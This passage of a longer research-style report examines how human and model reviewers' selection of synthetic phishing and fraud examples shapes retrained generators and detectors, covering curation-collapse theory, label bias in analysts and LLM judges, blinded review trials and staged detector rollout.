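Ferbach and colleagues assume that each new generator perfectly reproduces the distribution of the picked samples, which no real training run does. They prove that if the reward r also has an upper limit, the average of e^r rises every round as long as the samples differ in reward. Each increase is at least proportional to the variance of e^r. Over many rounds, the average approaches its maximum and the variance approaches zero.

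Strictly speaking, the loop removes variety in reward. If the first generator has some chance of producing samples with the maximum reward, the loop converges to that generator's output restricted to those samples. Fake invoices and bank-account letters would both survive, in their original proportions, if analysts liked them equally and liked nothing better. The theorem also implies that curation can't add anything new. If the first generator never mentions last month's payment, a detail in the letter to Dana, choosing among its letters won't add it. A real model might still produce that detail by generalising from the accepted letters.

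When each choice is made from a very large number of samples, t rounds of curation have the same result as reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of tuning a model to people's preferences. That method maximises reward while penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, here with a penalty weight of 1/t. A firm that cleans its data using analysts' verdicts may therefore be training the generator to please those analysts without realising it.

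Adding real data in every round prevents the collapse. In the example, if half of the training data were real letters, split evenly between plain and polished, the share of plain letters would settle at about 61%. With 10% real letters, it would settle at about 88%. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r still ends up higher than in the real data. They also prove a limit on how far the generator can drift, but only if curated samples make up less than 1/K of the training data, which is a quarter when people choose among four.

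The added data can also come from the first generator, which suits a firm that has hardly any real attacks. That would preserve the variety of its letters, including whatever was unrealistic about them.

The accompanying simulations used artificial points and CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. One simulation rewarded pictures according to a classifier's probability that they showed an aeroplane, and within ten rounds the generator produced almost only aeroplanes. Another used the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose as the reward. Although this reward did not specify a class, the classes' shares of the output became steadily more unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When real pictures made up two thirds of the training data, the shares stayed roughly equal.

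Analysts might do something similar if they keep the attacks they feel sure about. An email with a suspicious link is easier to be sure about than a polite letter with a new account number, so the loop could gradually remove the attacks that analysts most need to practise on.

### Rejecting what looks synthetic

Every text in this loop is synthetic, and the analysts usually know it. That knowledge alone need not change the mix of letters kept. If it cut the acceptance rates for plain and polished letters by a quarter each, the ratio would still be 1.65, and the firm would just discard more letters.

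However, a stricter threshold cuts the lower acceptance rate by a larger proportion. If the analysts raised their threshold by 0.45 standard deviations, as in an earlier example, the acceptance rates would fall from 66% to 49% and from 40% to 24%. The ratio between them would rise to about 2, and after five rounds 97% of the letters would be plain instead of 92%.

More seriously, analysts may select for the wrong quality. Suppose 60% of the polished letters and 40% of the plain ones describe a fraud that could work, but the analysts judge only by polish and favor the plain letters. Over five rounds, the share of letters with a workable fraud falls from 50% to 42%, while the overall acceptance rate rises from 53% to 64%. The firm could easily mistake that rise for progress.

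These numbers are invented, but if models now write about half of all spam, as Hao and colleagues estimate, a training set without machine style leaves out much of the spam that arrives. This would matter less for business email compromise, because people apparently still write most of it. Analysts may also reject texts for signs of machine writing that aren't real, since readers who learn that a text is machine-generated also find fault with sentences that are no different from the rest.

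### Course reviews that stopped looking synthetic

Aperstein and Apartsin (2026) documented a loop of this kind in *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*. They needed student reviews to train software that recognises what students praise or criticise about a course. Real reviews are usually confidential, so they had a language model write synthetic ones from a prompt that specified, for example, a negative opinion of the lecturer and a positive one of the course's relevance.

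In each of three cycles, a model acting as judge read 30 real and 30 synthetic reviews one at a time, classified each as real or synthetic, and gave reasons. Whenever it correctly recognised synthetic reviews, an editing step used its reasons to rewrite the prompt for the next cycle. The reasons it gave were overly polished prose, too much balance, and details that were specific but generic. The revised prompts included instructions to mention one or two things a student would actually remember and to avoid tidy contrasts.

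Correct detections fell from 5 to 1 to 0. The table also shows how many real reviews the judge called synthetic, calculated from its published accuracy.

| Cycle | Synthetic reviews called synthetic | Real reviews called synthetic | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 31 of 60 (52%) |
| Second | 1 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 26 of 60 (43%) |
| Third | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 26 of 60 (43%) |

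Even at the start, the judge could hardly tell synthetic reviews from real ones, because it called nearly all of them real. Its five correct detections may have been luck, and the reasons it gave for them may have little to do with how synthetic reviews differ from real ones. The editing step didn't include a check of whether the judge had rejected real reviews for the same reasons. By the third cycle, the judge called only four reviews synthetic. People had written all four, though with so few cases that could be chance.

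Aperstein and Apartsin don't claim that their reviews had become indistinguishable from real ones. They used one judge and one source of real reviews, and the final 43% has an uncertainty range of 32% to 56%.

The researchers then generated 10,000 reviews with the final prompt and compared them with three real collections. Among reviews that mentioned several aspects of a course, 50% to 72% of the real ones gave every aspect the same rating (positive, negative or neutral), compared with 22% of the synthetic ones. Students who like a course tend to like most things about it, but the researchers had drawn the opinion on each aspect independently.

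A judge who reads one review at a time can hardly notice this fault, because a student may well praise the lectures and criticise the exam. It shows only across many reviews. Analysts would have the same difficulty if every generated letter were plausible but nearly all set a Friday deadline. The comparison with real collections led Aperstein and Apartsin to draw an overall opinion first, which improved their reviews.

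Selecting reviews by how well their text supported their intended labels also helped. In a separate audit, the intended aspect and opinion matched the text only 42% of the time. Removing the worst-matching reviews reduced sentiment errors on one set of real student feedback, while training on only those reviews ruined performance on both real sets. The equivalent in security would be to check whether a letter meant as a threat actually contains a harmful request, regardless of how natural it sounds.

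That fits the theory in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* by Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025). They prove, for a simple linear classifier, that the benefit of curation depends on how well the generator's labels and the curator's judgement match the truth. With an excellent curator and plenty of data, it is best to keep easy examples if the generator's labels are often wrong and hard examples if they are rarely wrong. Good curation can also prevent a model from deteriorating when it trains on its own imperfect output. They tested their predictions on ImageNet photographs. In their model, a curator whose judgement is unrelated to the truth does no better than discarding examples at random.

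### Reviewers with different preferences

Repeatedly retraining a generator on selected outputs doesn't have to reduce variety if the selection follows several preferences. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models a case where a share of the choices follows one preference and the rest follow another. It proves that the generator keeps producing both preferences' favourite outputs if those favourites are different enough and neither preference dominates. The proof also assumes very many samples per choice, perfect retraining, and that everything except the two favourites becomes less common in each round.

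Suppose some analysts prefer emails with links and others prefer bank-account letters, and each group's reward for its favourite is higher by g. If the generator writes only these two kinds, the long-run share of emails with links is

(q(1 + e^g) − 1) / (e^g − 1)

or zero if that is negative, and 100% if it is above 1.

| Choices made by analysts who prefer links | Long-run share with g = 0.5 | Long-run share with g = 2 |
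|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 9% | 37% |
| 30% | 0% | 24% |

When preferences are weak, even a modest majority nearly eliminates the minority's favourite. Falahati and colleagues found something similar in a simulation with CIFAR-10 images. Their measure of variety among the classes was 1.10 when two preferences had equal influence, 0.79 when the split was 60/40, and 0.04 when it was 70/30, about the same as with a single preference. With five equally influential preferences, it was 1.69.

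They also tested the idea on text, but only on its length. They repeatedly retrained GPT-2 under two preferences, each for a different word count, and the lengths stayed more varied when the two target counts were further apart.

Analysts who have all learned to distrust polished prose share a preference, so adding more of them doesn't preserve variety. Variety also depends on how the firm combines their verdicts. If two analysts must independently approve every letter, a letter's chance of being kept is the product of their acceptance rates for it. This product acts like a single preference, and the letters that score highest on it come to dominate.

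### Generators that learn from each other

Generators can also train on each other's output, for instance when two suppliers of phishing examples share data. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that each learn from real data, unselected synthetic data and curated synthetic data, some of it from the other model. They prove that both models stabilize if each gets enough real data, but the proof relies on assumptions about training that large neural networks generally don't satisfy. They also derive a formula that shows whether slightly more curation at that stable point would bring a model's output closer to what its users want or move it further away.

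Curating for what users want brings a single model's output closer to it, but with two models it can push the output further away. In one simulation, two image generators had different users, one group preferring warm colours and the other cool ones. Raising the curated share of the first model's training data from 50% to 60% made its output more pleasing to its users when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the other model. In a setting where the other model supplied more, the same increase made the output less pleasing to them, because much of the added data reflected the opposite taste.

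Zhang and colleagues also give a small mathematical example in which curation pushes a text model in a direction its users like, but an image model's reaction reverses the effect. The example shows that the formula can come out negative, but repeated retraining would never reach the stable point it describes, because with the example's numbers, any deviation from that point grows by a factor of about 1.6 each time both models are updated in turn. A separate simulation with artificial data is more convincing. When the two models influenced each other strongly, more curation of one made the other worse by its own users' standards.

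The one experiment with text didn't show a reversal. One small language model learned to summarise long articles and another learned to paraphrase short texts, and each trained only on data from the other's task. Their scores on their own tasks hardly changed.

One supplier's analysts might keep letters that look human while the other's keep letters with obvious signs of fraud. The result with the image generators suggests that the first supplier could then pay for more review and end up with fewer of the letters its analysts want, if many of the additional letters reflect the other supplier's preferences.

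## How to review and retrain with less bias

A team should measure the label effect in its own analysts before trying to remove it, because otherwise the team may correct for a bias that its analysts don't have.

### A trial that separates the text from its label

The trial needs equal numbers of four kinds of text: human-written threats, human-written benign texts, machine-written threats and machine-written benign texts. Researchers randomly assign each analyst to blind review, true labels or swapped labels for the whole trial, and all three groups read the same texts.

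Real phishing emails are unreliable as the human-written half, because attackers may have used a model to write them. Old emails avoid that problem but are recognizably old. Having people and a model write from the same briefs is safer, with a few real attacks tested separately. Dana's email would then have four versions: a fraudulent and a genuine change of bank details, each written once by a person and once by a model. The emails also need headers and a supplier history, because nobody could tell the genuine change from the fraudulent one without them.

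Varying the author and the label separately matters because their effects can offset each other. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated the quality of written advice. A model's advice averaged 4.05 and human advice 3.46, but advice labelled "AI" averaged 3.60 and advice labelled "human" 3.91. If the two effects add up, a study with only true labels would have found a gap of about 0.3 between the model's and human advice, instead of about 0.6.

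In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) ran a trial similar to the proposed one, but outside security. Their 505 participants rated the logic of 32 news comments, half of which contained a fallacy. Each participant saw one of four labels on every comment, or none. Each article appeared with a sound comment for some participants and a fallacious one for others, so they couldn't tell from the topic whether a comment was fallacious.

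On a five-point scale, people rated fallacious comments 2.40 on average without a label, 2.53 with an "AI" label, and 3.35 with a "human" label. They rated sound comments similarly under every label. The "human" label made people worse at telling good reasoning from bad, which resembles a loss of sensitivity more than a shifted criterion. Comparing only the "AI" label with no label would have shown almost no effect. Security trials should likewise check whether analysts relax when an email is labeled as human-written.

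### How many analysts the trial needs

To compare two groups, researchers need roughly this many independent verdicts in each:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² p(1 − p) / Δ²

Here p is the average share of "threat" verdicts and Δ is the difference to detect. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a shift of 13.7 points around 50%, which Haverals and Martin found in literary preferences, n is about 210, so each group would need about 210 verdicts on threats and another 210 on benign texts.

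That shift is the difference between true and swapped labels. Detecting the 7.5-point difference between true labels and blind review would take about 700 verdicts per group. Comparing true labels with swapped ones therefore needs the fewest analysts, but it requires lying to some of them.

*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* accounts for the correlation between one analyst's verdicts by multiplying the required number of verdicts by 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of verdicts per analyst and ρ is their correlation, usually between 0 and 0.20. The table shows how many analysts each group would need to detect the 13.7-point shift.

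| Verdicts on threats per analyst | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 | ρ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31 | 40 | 59 |
| 30 | 18 | 28 | 48 |
| 100 | 13 | 23 | 44 |

Giving each analyst more emails soon stops helping. If ρ is 0.10, a group needs at least 21 analysts however many emails they read. Three groups of 28 require 84 analysts, more than many firms employ, so several firms might have to run the trial together. The trial should also use many different emails, because a label may matter for one email but not another.

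### Blind review in practice

In routine work, a firm can hide the origin of texts without lying about it. It can tell analysts that batches contain both human and machine writing, and then:

1. Mix texts so that both people and models have written some of the threats and some of the benign texts.
2. Replace file names with random codes, put all texts in the same layout, and remove traces of the generator such as an unfilled "[Company name]". Headers and links have to stay, because analysts need them, so the synthetic emails must have plausible ones too.
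3. Store the origin, including the model and the prompt, in a separate table that reviewers can't open.
4. Save the verdict first, and only then ask whether a person or a model wrote the text, with "don't know" as a third answer.

The person who prepares the batch has to know where each text came from, so they should not review the batch or discuss it with the reviewers. The review form should also have separate questions for threat and origin.

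The guesses show how well the blinding worked. Medical researchers use *Bang's blinding index*, which is the share of correct guesses minus the share of wrong ones, with "don't know" counted in the total. If analysts attribute 45 of 100 machine-written emails to a model and 25 to a person, and don't know about 30, the index is 0.20. It is about 0 for random guessing and 1 if every guess is correct. The firm should calculate it separately for human-written emails, because an analyst who always answers "model" scores 1 on the machine-written ones even if they can't tell the two kinds apart.

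However, a correct guess doesn't prove that origin influenced the verdict. In *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, Lensen, Afroz and colleagues (2026) randomly chose when women in two fertility trials were asked to guess whether they had received the real procedure or a sham. Of the women who had the real procedure and were first asked at the end, all nine who had become pregnant guessed correctly, compared with 29 of the 57 who hadn't. The trials found no evidence that the procedure affected pregnancy, so the women probably based their guesses on whether they had become pregnant. Similarly, an analyst who has just called an email a threat may guess that a model wrote it because she knows that attackers use models.

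Asking before the verdict would be worse, since the question would make the analyst think about origin while she judges. Asking after every email would have the same effect on the next one. A firm could instead ask about a few randomly chosen emails at the end of the session.

No study seems to have tested whether blind review improves security verdicts. The best evidence comes from medicine. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 47 studies. In trials that used both blinded and unblinded assessors, the odds ratios were about 14% more favourable to the treatment when the assessors knew who had received it. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a larger difference, about 36%, for subjective yes-or-no outcomes, though from only one study. It found almost no difference in studies that pooled subjective and objective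 outcomes. By analogy, blinding should help most with emails like Dana's, where the verdict depends on the wording, and least where a known malicious link determines the verdict.

For analysts who often use language models and may recognise machine writing, a low index is a more useful goal than perfect secrecy.

### Consent to false labels

Swapping labels means telling employees something false, so it needs more justification than hiding a text's origin. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* recommends *authorised deception*, in which people are told before they agree to take part that some information may be misleading, but not which information. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* objects that participants will then try to work out what is false. Analysts may be particularly good at this because their job involves looking for deception.

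The researchers must also explain the deception afterwards. Under the psychologists' code of conduct quoted in *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, they should do so preferably when a person's participation ends, and at the latest when data collection ends, and they should let participants withdraw their data. The paper argues that these steps don't repair the dishonesty, because nobody can consent to a deception in retrospect. Employees may find it hard to refuse a request from their manager, so someone outside the analysts' chain of command should recruit them. Verdicts on texts with swapped labels must never enter the training data.

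Some researchers avoid deception. The participants in *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) knew they were rating simulated phishing messages. They could compare many messages and explain their reasoning, but the study couldn't test whether they would have spotted the phishing in an inbox that also contained legitimate mail.

### When reviewers should know how a text was made

Hiding the origin also takes away information that can speed up the work. *Human-in-the-Loop Synthetic Text Data Inspection with Provenance Tracking* (Kang, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2024) presents INSPECTOR, a tool for reviewing training texts that software has made by altering existing ones. The software deletes words, swaps in synonyms or adds typing errors, and the new text keeps the old label even if it no longer fits. For example, deleting words from "ends up being surprisingly dull" can leave "up being surprising",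 still labelled "negative".

Fifteen students searched a set of altered film reviews and a set of altered tweets for texts whose labels were still correct. Each student had up to 20 minutes per set, and used INSPECTOR for one set and a plain version of the tool for the other.

| | Texts marked as correctly labelled, plain tool | With INSPECTOR | Accuracy, plain tool | With INSPECTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
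| Film reviews | 82 | 277 | 88% | 85.3% |
| Tweets | 63 | 259 | 89.1% | 90.0% |

INSPECTOR made the students three to four times as productive at finding usable texts. It didn't make them significantly more accurate, and the study didn't measure how many wrong labels they caught. If the accuracy figures apply to the film reviews they marked, about 41 mislabelled reviews would have entered the training data with INSPECTOR and about 10 without it, a similar share of the total in both cases.

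Much of the speed probably came from marking texts in groups. Students could accept all the texts produced by the same alteration at once, and 11 of the 15 did. A wrong decision then mislabels the whole group. Compared with the same number of random texts, the selected texts still reduced the success rate of attacks on the trained model from 50% to 34% for tweets, and from 61% to 59% for film reviews.

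INSPECTOR also displayed quality scores and a language model's predicted label, so nobody can tell how much the information about alterations contributed. The students rated that information slightly more useful than the other aids, but one student ignored it "in order to give an unbiased opinion".

These results are consistent with the case for blind review. Software had altered every text in the study, so an "AI-generated" label would not have helped the students tell the texts apart. Knowing *how* the software had altered each text did help them, because thePE of change is evidence about whether the text's original label still fits. Deleting a word can reverse the meaning by removing a "not", whereas adding a neutral emoji rarely changes it.

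What a reviewer should see therefore depends on the task:

| Task | What the reviewer should see |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether a text is a threat, for a training label | Nothing about the origin |
| Rating how convincing a generated text is | Nothing about the origin, with human-written texts mixed in |
| Checking whether an altered text still fits its label | The text alone for a first verdict, then the alteration |
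| Finding out why a generator writes poor texts | The model, the prompt and any alterations |
| Clearing reported mail that may include the firm's own tests | Whether the firm sent it |

These recommendations rest mainly on reasoning, since nobody seems to have compared blind review with full information for each task. When a reviewer gives a verdict both before and after learning a text's origin, the firm should store both verdicts. It can then see how often knowing the origin changes the verdict and, for gold items, whether the change is right.

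### Replacing analysts with model judges

A firm can't avoid this problem just by having a language model give the verdicts, because models respond to labels too. In the experiment with Queneau's stories, they did so more strongly than people did.

Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, tested a more realistic kind of label. They took 150 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference that requires authors to state how they used AI, and changed only that statement. Each version described either no AI use, help with writing, help with code, help with research, an AI agent that ran the experiments, or an AI that did everything. Six AI reviewers then rated the papers from 0 to 10, producing 23,652 reviews.

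Statements about help with writing, code or research made no significant difference, and any penalty was probably at most about 0.2 points. The table shows the average change for the other two statements, compared with "no AI". Five of the reviewers were language models that either gave a rating straight away or wrote a review first. Jev outputs probabilities instead of text, so it couldn't write a review.

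| Reviewer | AI agent: rating only | AI agent: after a review | AI author: rating only | AI author: after a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (most likely rating) | −0.11 | – | −2.42 | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.45 | −0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14 | −0.03 | −4.12 | −0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09 | +0.03 | −0.42 | −0.47 |
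| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.48 | −0.32 | −0.52 | −0.43 |

All six raters scored papers significantly lower when an AI had supposedly done everything. For the AI agent, only Jev, Sonnet and Argon gave significant penalties. Each statement had only one wording, so part of the effect may come from details of that wording. For instance, the "AI author" statement was the only one about AI use that didn't say the authors took responsibility.

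Small penalties could still change many decisions. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the best-rated 27.4% of papers, then changed the statement of one accepted paper at a time to "AI agent". For the three reviewers with a significant penalty, the conference rejected 8 to 18 percentage points more of these papers than it would have after a second review with the statement unchanged. A firm that quarantines every email scoring above a fixed threshold has the same problem with emails near that threshold. It should count how many decisions a label changes, as well as measure the average shift in score.

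Even a file name can act as a label. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had three models score the writing in four of his own documents under six names, such as "Document_from_Sergey" and "Document_from_ChatGPT". Naming a file after an AI model lowered the average score from two judges and raised it from the third, Sonnet, typically by 0.1 to 0.2 points out of 10. The effect varied by document, and the largest difference was 0.85 points. In a second experiment with 90 machine-written texts, all three judges scored files named after AI models slightly lower than files named after people. Popov suggests scrambling such metadata, and Leysen and colleagues suggest hiding the AI-use statement from reviewers.

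Model judges can still be biased about machine writing after labels are removed. When the file name gave no hint, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon scored texts from their own model families 0.34 and 0.55 points higher than expected, while Sonnet scored its own family's texts 0.28 lower. If a firm used models from the same family to write training emails and choose which to keep, this bias could affect every round of curation.

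Some evidence also favours model judges. The three models that Nahar and colleagues tested gave fallacious comments much the same ratings under every label, unlike the human participants. But the models separated sound comments from fallacious ones less clearly than people who saw no label, with a rating gap of 0.7 to 1.2 points compared with about 1.4. In this experiment, hiding the label from people would have worked better than replacing them with models.

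A judge that ignores labels is still useless if it can't tell good work from bad. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models gave clearly rejected and clearly accepted papers almost the same average scores, between 7.0 and 7.2, while human reviewers' averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. The comparison favours the humans, because their scores usually influence which papers a conference accepts, but that doesn't explain why the models' scores barely differed between the two groups.

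In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) used special training to reduce twelve biases in model judges, such as a preference for longer answers, but bias from origin labels wasn't among them. A firm should therefore put a model judge through the same crossed trial as its analysts, using its own emails. This is cheap, since Popov's first experiment cost about $36 for 10,944 scores. Until a model passes, the firm should use it at most as a second reader, with a person reviewing the email again when the model disagrees with the analyst.

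### Controls between the verdict and the next detector

Balanced feedback and recalibration can improve analysts' verdicts, and random audits can bring in texts that the detector would not have flagged. Some errors will remain, but a firm can limit the damage they do.

With each verdict, the firm should record the reviewer, the time and the interface, including every label, score or suggestion on the screen. Good evidence shows that these conditions affect verdicts. INSPECTOR changed how many texts students accepted, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's penalty for an AI author fell from 4.12 points to 0.51 when the model wrote a review first. Only reasoning supports the claim that keeping such records leads to a better detector. Suppose a software update mistakenly shows a "synthetic" banner for a week. With the records, the firm can find that week's verdicts and have them reviewed again without the banner,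 instead of having to trust all its recent verdicts or none. It should keep the records out of performance reviews, because an analyst who feels watched may flag harmless emails to be safe.

The firm also needs test data with *separately adjudicated* labels, meaning labels decided by people who didn't supply the training verdicts. Where possible, these people should use evidence from outside the text, such as a phone call to the freight company about Dana's email. Earlier studies give good evidence of the problem, because models got inflated scores when they had helped to create the labels used to test them. Separate adjudication follows as a remedy, but it has had little direct testing in security. The test set should contain threats and benign texts in both human and machine style, so that the firm can calculate separate error rates. With 200 machine-written threats, it could measure a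 recall of 80% to within about 5.5 percentage points.

A new detector should go into service in stages. At first, it can score live mail while the old detector still makes the decisions. Analysts then review a sample of the emails on which the two disagree, without knowing which detector flagged them. If the results are good, the firm switches a few mailboxes to the new detector, then the rest, and keeps the old version and its training data in case it has to go back. This advice is based mainly on reasoning, with some support from examples of updates that went badly wrong, such as the retraining on random samples in Ndichu and colleagues' tests. No study covered here compared staged with immediate updates in a retraining loop.

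After going back to the old detector, the firm still has to search people's inboxes for fraudulent emails that the new one delivered. It also has to check the verdicts analysts gave on texts the new detector selected before training on those verdicts.

A firm that compares each detector only with its predecessor can also miss a slow decline. In the earlier toy model with a 20% miss rate, recall falls from 0.80 to 0.65 over five rounds, but never by more than about 3 points in any round. If the firm rejects an update only when recall drops by more than 5 points, it would approve all five. If it also compared each new version with the original detector, it would reject the second. It would have to keep adding recent attacks to the test data, because the original detector's results on old emails are a poor guide to current attacks.
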